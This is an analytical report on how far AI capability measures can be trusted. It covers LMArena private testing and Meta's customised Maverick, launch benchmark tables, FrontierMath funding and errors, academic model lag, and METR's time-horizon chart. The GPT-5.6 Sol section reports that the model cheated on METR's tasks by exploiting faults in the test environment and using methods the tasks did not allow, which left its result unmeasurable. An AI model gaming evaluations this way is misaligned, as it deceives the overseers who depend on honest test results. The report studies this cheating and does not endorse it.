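LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests and added the downloadable version to the site. It said in a statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the ranked model was customised to please human voters (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The downloadable version ranked 32nd on 12 April, though the differences between models' scores were often marginal, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

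Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said in an interview quoted by Willison (2025) that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that ranked near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap, and the experimental version probably was much better at winning votes. But Meta's users could not get that version, and no statistical correction would have made its score evidence about the released model.

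### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of the criticism, and some of its objections hold up well.

LMArena mainly objected to the size of the simulated gain, which it said came from an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. In its own simulation, with 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, choosing the best variant raised the score by only about 11 points. That is plausible, since the best of 50 equally good variants should score about 14 points too high if the standard error is 6.3, and Singh and colleagues' own rougher formula gives 18. Their larger simulated gains also include real differences in quality between variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note to which LMArena contributed its analysis, argues that these differences should not be mixed with gains from chance, because helping a company find its best model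 is part of what a benchmark is for.

Choosing the best variant is ordinary product development, but Meta did not release the variant that won. The argument also depends on Arena votes reflecting what makes a model useful elsewhere, which the training experiment gives some reason to doubt. Even when a company does release the winner, the score describes its best attempt at pleasing Arena voters. A rival that entered one model may have equally good ones it never tried there.

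LMArena also said that the effect of luck on a score shrinks as new votes arrive. This is true, but at the time LMArena listed a model once it had 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing. A launch-day score could therefore be based largely on the votes that led the company to choose that model. After the model's vote count doubled, half of the effect of luck would remain. The score would eventually settle, but only after journalists had reported the launch.

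LMArena pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B were within each other's margins of error. This is consistent with Singh and colleagues' point that a company can pick the higher of two scores that differ only by chance.

The dispute over open models' share of the contests is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.8%, which LMArena objected to, covers only fully open-source models. They report another 29.7% for other downloadable models, which brings their total to 38.6%, close to the 40.9% that LMArena gives.

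LMArena denied favouring large companies, saying that any provider could test as many variants as the system had room for. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. It also denied having a secret policy, and LMSYS (2024), the organisation then behind the site, had announced in March 2024 that companies could test unreleased models anonymously. However, LMArena promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants. This suggests that the existing policy did not, so a small laboratory could have read it without realising that 27 entries were allowed.

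LMArena's last objection concerned the training experiment, in which the win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. It noted that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions and that an AI model judges the answers, so the result doesn't show a gain of that size on the live site. The criticism is fair. Singh and colleagues reply in effect that ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings, but a test can rank existing models correctly and still exaggerate the gain from training on similar questions.

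### What 27 tries are worth in points

The previous section gave the expected overstatement for the best of 27 equally good variants as 2.0 standard errors. In Arena points, that depends on how many votes each variant received:

| Votes per variant | Standard error | Expected overstatement, best of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 22 |
| 2,000 | 7.8 | 16 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 13 |
| 12,000 | 3.2 | 6 |

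With 3,000 votes per version, 13 of the 1,417 points that Meta advertised for Maverick could have been luck. Shortly before Maverick's launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 1,437 points and GPT-4o followed with 1,406, according to *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*. Without the 13 points, Maverick would have scored 1,404, just behind GPT-4o. Luck could therefore have put Maverick in second place, but not plausibly in first.

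This calculation assumes that all 27 variants were equally good, which they almost certainly weren't. If their true ratings instead had a standard deviation of 20 points, a value that Singh and colleagues use as an illustration, the winner's score would be about 42 points above the variants' average. Of those points, 38 would be real and 4 would be luck, so LMArena is right that real differences would account for most of such a gain. Outsiders can't tell which calculation is closer to the truth without the other 26 scores.

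On other leaderboards, 13 points can move a model several places. In June 2025, the top two models were 32 points apart, but only 8 points separated third place from sixth, according to a copy in Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025). The top scores were closer together on 22 November 2026, when the five best on the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) were 1,527, 1,520, 1,512, 1,512 and 1,507. An extra 13 points would have lifted the model in tenth place to third.

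### Private testing since 2025

In September 2025 the site changed its policy to state openly that all providers may test multiple variants before release (LMArena, 2025). Later that month, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began marking a model's score as "preliminary" if the company had tested the model anonymously, until enough new votes arrived after release. This is broader than LMArena's original promise, which covered only companies that tested more than 10 models in parallel. But the promise specified 2,000 new votes, while the policy requires only "enough".

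Arena's policy of 30 April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also addresses the problem that Maverick exposed. A company that wants a public score up to two weeks before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in late October 2026, still lets a company test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw any of them. But once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test and the score will appear. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private variant's score and to limit how many variants each company can test at once, for example to three. Arena has done neither, so readers still can't tell how many variants a company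 tested to get a published score.

Arena could get the effect of a repeat test by calculating a released model's rating only from votes cast after its release. It did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

### Reading an Arena rank from 2024 or 2025

A large gap from this period, such as 100 points, still shows that Arena users clearly preferred one model's answers, because luck from a few dozen private tries cannot explain it. A 10-point gap at launch is weak evidence of any difference, particularly if one company tested many more variants than the other. Gaps of either size may not apply to the released model if the company submitted a different version for ranking. A high rank for style or helpfulness in chat is also not evidence that a model can do long or difficult work.

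The leaderboard is less reliable as a measure of the pace of progress. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the conditions of comparison stay the same, but visitors' questions changed. For example, the share in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Retired models were never tested on the newer questions. When Singh and colleagues simulated four models under a changing mix of questions, retiring one halfway through changed the final ranking.

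Frequent changes at the top of the leaderboard can also make progress look faster than it is. In November 2024 a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Google model took the lead on the 21st. Singh and colleagues think it unlikely that Google could have done this without testing several variants at once. If so, the three new leaders in eight days reflected when the companies chose to publish rather than three separate advances that week.

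## Benchmark tables in model launches

A model launch usually includes a table of benchmark scores that compares the new model with older models and rivals. The company typically ran many of these tests itself and always chose which to show. The evidence that the scores are accurate is much more reassuring than the evidence on how companies choose which results to show.

### How accurate the scores are

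Epoch AI checked the accuracy of developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of 198 science questions. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had tested and compared its own score with the one in the developer's launch material.

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
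| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. Even Meta's figure for Llama 4 Maverick shows no significant difference, although the Arena score that Meta advertised for Maverick belonged to a different version of the model. Mistral had not published a score, so its row uses an outside evaluator's figure that Mistral endorsed.

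With these margins, though, the check would have found a significant difference only if a developer had exaggerated by roughly 4 to 6 points. Pooling the rows gives a tighter estimate. The seven scores that developers published themselves were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, with a standard error of about 1 point, which is consistent with anything from no exaggeration to 3 points. An error of 3 points hardly matters for judging several years of progress, but it could change which of two rivals seems to be ahead.

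The comparison also covers only one benchmark and one model per developer. It leaves out the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic's score was 10 points above Epoch AI's, because Anthropic had a better model by then. As of November 2026, it still included no model from 2026. GPQA Diamond is easy to rerun on a public model, so outsiders would probably catch a company that made up a score. Agent benchmark scores are harder for them to check, because the scaffold and the token budget matter more, and they can't check scores on internal benchmarks at all.

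### Which benchmarks the companies choose

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 developers highlighted in their launch announcements for 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks it found, 89 (38.5%) were highlighted for only one model, and 146 (63.2%) by only one developer. The most common benchmark, a set of competition problems named AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16%.

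A benchmark that appears in only one launch can't show progress, and one that only one developer reports can't show who is ahead, unless someone else runs it on other models. Even scores on a shared benchmark may not be comparable. For example, OpenAI reported SWE-bench Verified on 477 of its 500 tasks, while Anthropic used 489 for one model and all 500 for later ones.

Choosing benchmarks after seeing the results can exaggerate progress even if every score is correct. Suppose a company runs 40 benchmarks, and its new model's gains over the old one follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 3. If the launch table shows only the ten largest gains, they will average about 8.7 points. Rerunning the tests would not correct this figure, because the model did improve by that much on those ten benchmarks. But a reader who takes the table as typical will overestimate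 the average improvement by nearly three-quarters. If the company picks a new top ten at each launch, a reader who adds up the gains across launches will add up the errors too. Following the same benchmarks through every launch avoids most of this problem, but few benchmarks stay in the announcements long enough.

How often companies choose this way is unknown, because Baack and colleagues recorded the benchmarks that companies highlighted, and nobody outside the companies has a list of those they ran. Companies also have innocent reasons to change benchmarks. Leading ones often become too easy within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues. About 60% of the benchmarks in the 2025 announcements dated from 2024 or 2025. Some of the new ones test skills that companies had only recently begun to advertise, such as planning and using tools over many steps.

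The study's design also makes the reporting look more fragmented than it is. A benchmark published in December 2025 had little chance of appearing twice that year, and one that appeared once in 2025 may also have appeared in 2024 or 2026. The study excludes model cards, which may contain results that the announcements omit.

Some of the choices are harder to attribute to saturation. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used on their own models, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. These may be good tests, but their designers know what their models do well. Developers also label the same benchmark differently. LiveCodeBench is a coding test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A claim to lead in "reasoning" therefore means little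 unless the reader knows which benchmarks it is based on.

Companies also seem willing to keep citing a benchmark after errors in it are known. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test of expert knowledge, had answers that published research contradicts. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions that year came after the estimate.

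A single missing score is weak evidence that a company is hiding a result. Even the most popular benchmark was absent from more than half of the 2025 announcements, partly because some of the models generate images or video. A company may also drop a benchmark it used to report because its earlier models already scored close to full marks.

### FrontierMath and the o3 announcement

In one well-known case, OpenAI had paid for a benchmark that it highlighted in a model launch. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, its set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced o3, then its most powerful reasoning model, with a FrontierMath score of 25.2%. The previous best score was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

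Few people knew how closely OpenAI was involved. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a planned holdout set of 50 problems. The contract required Epoch AI to get permission before disclosing OpenAI's role. Epoch AI asked before announcing the benchmark in November but got permission only in time for the o3 announcement. It then acknowledged the partnership, but did not explain who owned the problems or could see them until January 2025, after *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised the issue.

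The mathematicians who wrote the problems had reason to feel misled. More than 60 contributed, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to the LessWrong post. They had signed confidentiality agreements and had been told not to email about the problems, to prevent leaks. Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open with them, and that its contract would have allowed it to say that an AI company was the sponsor.

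It is unclear whether access to the problems helped o3. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on them, and one of its researchers said the company had not used them to guide o3's development at all. Outsiders couldn't verify this. Even without training on the answers, a company can benefit by using the problems to choose between training methods or model versions. But the problems were only a few months old when OpenAI announced o3, so it had little time to do this.

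Later results allow a rough test of whether access helps. FrontierMath has since gained a harder section, Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions at the time, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. Across two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, including five of the 20 held back (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had (11%). If OpenAI had trained on its 28 problems, GPT-5 Pro should have solved a larger share of them than of the other 20. But eight problems are too few to rule out a small benefit, and GPT-5 Pro is a much later model than o3.

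In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%, compared with the 25.2% OpenAI had reported in December. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* gives two possible reasons: OpenAI had tested a pre-release version, and the set of problems had changed since then. OpenAI may also have given the model much more computing power than Epoch AI did. None of these explanations would make the December figure false. Outsiders could have told them apart if OpenAI had published its result for each problem, the number of attempts and the token budget.

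Both figures are far above 2%, so o3 was a real advance, but the size of the advance depends on which figure is used. On the kind of scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, going from 2% to 10% covers about 60% of the distance from 2% to 25.2%. The higher figure describes what OpenAI could achieve internally in December 2024, and the lower one is closer to what a customer could get four months later. Either could go on a trend line if every other point measures the same kind of result.

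### FrontierMath since then

Errors in FrontierMath's problems turned out to be a bigger issue than the benchmark's funding. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure was 42%. On 12 June, Epoch AI released a second version, described in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, leaving 338.

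Scores rose for all the models after the correction, but their order stayed much the same, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from about 35% to 72.5%.

Plotting scores from the original and corrected versions of Tier 4 on one line misstates the pace of progress. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro set a record of 31% in January 2026 by solving 15 of 48 problems. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June, 57 points higher. But 19 of the 50 original problems had errors. If no model could get credit for those, the highest possible score was about 62%, and GPT-5.2 Pro had already solved about half of the solvable problems. On that assumption, fixing the test accounted for a third of the apparent gain, and the real gain was closer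 to 38 points, which is still very fast.

OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath. Twelve problems are public, and Epoch AI's published scores normally come from the private ones. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4, 13 points behind Claude Fable 5, which also scored 87% on the easier Tiers 1–3. So the leader in June was a model whose developer, Anthropic, had no access to OpenAI's share of the problems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* has since named OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the leader on mathematics benchmarks. Scores this high leave little room for FrontierMath to measure further progress.

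Epoch AI set different terms for its newer benchmarks of unsolved problems. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* introduced one that was paid for by a charity, Schmidt Sciences. Any company can buy access to the programs that check its answers, on the same terms. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced another, which gives each model one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, for an official score of 3%. With larger budgets and repeated attempts it solved five, but Epoch AI reported those attempts separately and left the official score unchanged. If OpenAI had presented o3's result that way, readers would have known in December how much of the 25.2% depended on the test conditions.

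### Academic papers and older models

Launch tables show the newest models, often at their best. Academic papers tend to understate what current models can do, because researchers often test older or cheaper models and then take months to publish.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models tested in academic papers were behind the best models available. They searched a database of academic work for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mention language models, and used an AI model to pick out 18,574 that tested a named model on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. For each paper, they subtracted the Epoch Capabilities Index score of the best model tested from the score of the best model publicly available at the time of testing.

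The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so the median gap is equivalent to about nine months of progress.

That estimate depends heavily on when the testing took place, and only 18.4% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full gave a date. For the rest, they assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months. Researchers who record the date may also choose their models more carefully, so the gap for the other papers could well be larger. Assuming a delay of a year lowers the overall median to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it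 to 14.84. The no-delay figure roughly compares the tested model with the best one available on the day the paper came out, a gap of about a year.

Slow publication explains only part of the gap. In the first quarter of 2026, a paper's best model was still most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. In 185 of the 3,868 papers from 2026, the best model was GPT-3.5 or older. Many of these papers identify the model only as "ChatGPT", which the researchers counted as GPT-3.5, but a more generous reading lowers the median gap only to 9.01 points.

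Readers can easily miss how old the tested model was. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% of the full texts report whether reasoning was switched on. A headline that AI fails at diagnosis may therefore rest on an old model with reasoning switched off. The researchers propose a reporting checklist to make such details visible.

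This literature probably understates what current AI can do, but the study doesn't show by how much, because the researchers did not rerun any of the experiments with newer models. They expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested more outdated models than papers with positive ones, but found no such pattern. The difference was −0.29 points, with a margin of error that included zero. Outdated models therefore don't explain why some papers are negative and others positive. But positive papers can understate capability too, since a newer model might have done even better.

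The gap is also growing, by an estimated 4.07 points a year, which matters more for judging the pace of progress. If the best models gain 14 points a year, the models in the papers gain only about 10, and someone who follows AI through academic papers will underestimate its pace by nearly 30%. The gap could grow even if researchers are not getting slower, because the same delay in months leaves a paper further behind when models improve faster.

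## METR's time-horizon data

METR often adds a new model's time horizon to its chart within weeks of the model's release, while academic papers often reach readers long after the tests they describe.

The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR's time-horizon chart as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors. METR is a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. It is funded mainly by philanthropies, though the major AI companies give it computing credits in exchange for help testing their models.

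### How METR calculates a time horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers timed professionals with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, who attempted the tasks with the same tools as the AI models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, a kind of average that gives one very slow person less weight. Of the 170 tasks in the original suite, 66 were single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 took between a minute and about 30 hours, and seven were research problems rated at eight hours each. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

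METR then runs each AI model on the tasks several times (eight in the original paper, six now). A program marks each run as a success or a failure, and people review any run that looks like cheating.

The next step is to fit a curve to the model's successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same kind of curve, but in place of human working time it has a difficulty score calculated from the models' own results.

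Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks once each, four at each of five lengths:

| Task length | Tasks solved | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3 of 4 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 3 of 4 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 of 4 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 of 4 | 20% |

These results almost perfectly fit a curve on which the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. On this curve, the odds are even at one hour, which is the 50% horizon, and four to one at 15 minutes, which is the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues reported almost the same horizons (59 and 15 minutes) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in their study.

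A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person an hour, not to how long the AI can work alone. When the AI succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the METR page that has the chart, reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

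METR estimates the pace of progress by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. They were more confident in this trend than in any one model's horizon. If the suite contains tasks that are unusually easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the doubling time hardly changes.

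### The January 2026 revision

In January 2026 METR revised its task suite. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228, and it changed 53 others. Most of the tasks it changed or removed had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, software built by AISI.

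For models released since 2023, the measured doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, although no AI model or release date had changed. The measured growth rate therefore rose from 4.6 times a year to 6.9.

The steeper trend came from lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models:

| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
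| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled 5.7 times by the old estimates and 6.5 times by the new ones. About four-fifths of the difference comes from a drop of only two minutes in GPT-4's estimate. Doublings depend on ratios, so taking two minutes off a short horizon can change the count more than adding half an hour to a long one.

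METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. If so, much of the faster pace is a composition effect, meaning it comes from a change in which tasks are counted. METR attributes only a small part of the revision to the new software. It also re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models on the old chart, because the others were no longer available, needed different tools or had been far from the leading edge.

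METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. The doubling time measured from 2019 stayed at 196 days, although the points fitted a straight line slightly less well. Measured from 2024, it fell from 109 days on the old tasks to 89 on the new ones. A quoted METR doubling time can therefore be anywhere from about three months to more than six, depending on the starting year and the task suite.

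The new suite is probably better, because it has more long tasks and narrowed the uncertainty about recent models. The 95% interval for the post-2023 doubling time is still wide, at 107 to 161 days, or growth of about 5 to 11 times a year, though even the lower end is very fast.

The main weakness is in the data for the longest tasks. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the other 26. In an earlier note on the method's limits, one of the original paper's main authors passed on a colleague's warning about this. If METR has systematically misjudged the length of long tasks, it could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

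### Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2026 METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its data with a time horizon of about 14.5 hours. On 3 March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5 to 66 hours, so the correction was small compared with the uncertainty. At the post-2023 rate of progress, going from 5 to 66 hours takes about 16 months.

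The 20-task example shows why the uncertainty grows. If the slope of the curve stays the same, a model that solves 11 tasks instead of 10 has a horizon of 77 minutes instead of 60. But a model that solves 19 instead of 18 has a horizon of 28 hours instead of 13. If a model solves all 20, the fit sets no upper limit, even though the longest task takes only four hours. METR also fits the slope, so its numbers differ a little, but its estimates have the same problem. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 8 or 20 hours.

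Many people took Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as a sign that progress was speeding up. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, was released only two and a half months earlier and had a horizon of about five hours. If horizons double every 196 days, the next model should have reached about 6.5 hours in that time, compared with 7.4 hours for a doubling time of 131 days and 9 hours for 89 days. All three values are inside the interval for Opus 4.6, so its result is consistent with the slow trend as well as the fast one. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because both models are tested on the same tasks, but they are not precise enough to show whether progress sped up.

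The 12-hour estimate still contained some information. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. In March, she called such forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), but warned against taking the 12 hours literally. That seems a sensible use of a noisy measurement, because a model that solves some of the hardest tasks in the suite is very likely better than one that doesn't, even if nobody can say whether it is twice as good.

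In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for its time horizon. METR now notes on the page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Plotting Mythos Preview at exactly 16 hours treats the lower bound as an estimate, and will understate progress if the true figure is much higher.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and that the test would have plenty of room left if METR demanded 80% or 95%. The objection has some merit. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours, and the suite has more tasks around that length. But METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same curve, so the 80% figure is not a separate measurement, and a model's results on the hardest tasks can change it. According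 to METR's note on the method's limits, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, almost all of them free of errors.

The choice of success threshold has made little difference to the measured pace of progress. In the original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. The threshold matters much more to someone deciding whether to hand a task to an AI, because the 80% horizon was roughly a fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

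### Which models METR measures

METR tells readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. In August 2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without an estimate. METR attributes these gaps mainly to its limited capacity. An evaluation normally takes at least one or two weeks, because staff have to choose a scaffold, fix broken tasks and check suspicious runs. To test an open model, they also need a hosting company that runs it correctly and does not keep the private tasks.

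METR prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of AI acting on its own. It also evaluates some models to answer a research question or out of curiosity. Its stated policy is to publish once a model is public and METR has an estimate it "can stand behind".

Gaps caused by staff shortages should not bias the trend much, because they don't depend on how well a model did. METR also leaves out estimates it can't stand behind, which is more of a problem because the strongest models are the hardest to measure with the current tasks and so are more likely to be missing. In August the newest point on the page was still Mythos Preview, added three months earlier. Anyone who concluded from the lack of a new record that progress had slowed would have been misled by the limits of the test.

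A smaller bias may work in the opposite direction, making the trend too steep. The trend follows the leading models, and as their time-horizon estimates become more uncertain, luck inflates the highest ones more. The errors in different models' estimates tend to go in the same direction, which limits this effect.

Readers can partly fill the gaps in METR's data with other benchmarks. Naam describes a rule of thumb that equates five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index with one doubling of the 80% horizon. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, the rule implies a doubling every 130 days, almost exactly METR's post-2023 figure. This match is only weak confirmation, because the rule was derived from models that METR had measured. The rule is more useful for checking whether a model that METR skipped was far off the trend.

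METR also tests some models before release, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September, according to its *Updates*. Early access does not guarantee a usable estimate, and an evaluation in June had failed to produce one.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) reported in June that it could not robustly measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. The model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods the task did not allow. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold.

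The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | More than 270 | Not given |

The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, or about 20 months of progress at the post-2023 rate. METR considered none of them robust.

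Each rule for scoring runs in which a model cheats has a fault. The model might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding such runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a small change to the test might have produced a different estimate.

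Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that METR's usual rule, reported alone, would have put the new model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview. The highest figure alone would have suggested an enormous leap. METR published all three of its figures, which let readers see that the test had failed to measure the model's time horizon.

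METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement may well be right, but it isn't new evidence about the trend, because METR partly relied on the trend to reach it.

METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect secrets and did not lead it to change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. This restriction does not apply to METR's ordinary measurements of public models.

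### Criticism and reanalysis

Because METR releases its data, critics can argue about particular tasks and timings. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes the most detailed case that the chart provides almost no evidence of AI's effect on real work.

Part of this case is that the tasks are unrealistic. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a situation that keeps changing. Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the main result. Even the messiest task scored no more than 8 out of 16, and the average was 3.2, while the researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

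Kwa and colleagues agree that messiness lowers success rates, by about 8 percentage points for each extra point of messiness. But they found that models had improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in each half. This is a good defence of the trend, at least within the range of messiness they tested, but not of the horizon as a measure of what AI can do in an ordinary job. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks inside OpenAI in October 2026.

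Witkin's more serious objection concerns the people METR timed. METR recruited most of them through its staff's professional contacts and had only about three successful timings per task. It also paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly, although they could earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating everyone else's time.

METR concedes that its timings don't reflect how long a task would take an expert who knows the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some repair jobs on METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. By that measure, a two-hour horizon might correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's time. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours.

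Slow timers affect the trend only if they are slower on some lengths of task than on others. In METR's note on the method's limits, the author argues that even such an error would hardly change the doubling time, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. This argument is more convincing for the trend since 2019 than for recent years. If METR has overestimated the length of the tasks that determine Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by a factor of two, but has the tasks for GPT-4 right, the growth between the two models falls from 6.5 doublings to 5.5, and the doubling time rises from 131 days to 155. Progress would still be fast, but most of the speed-up that METR reported in January would disappear.

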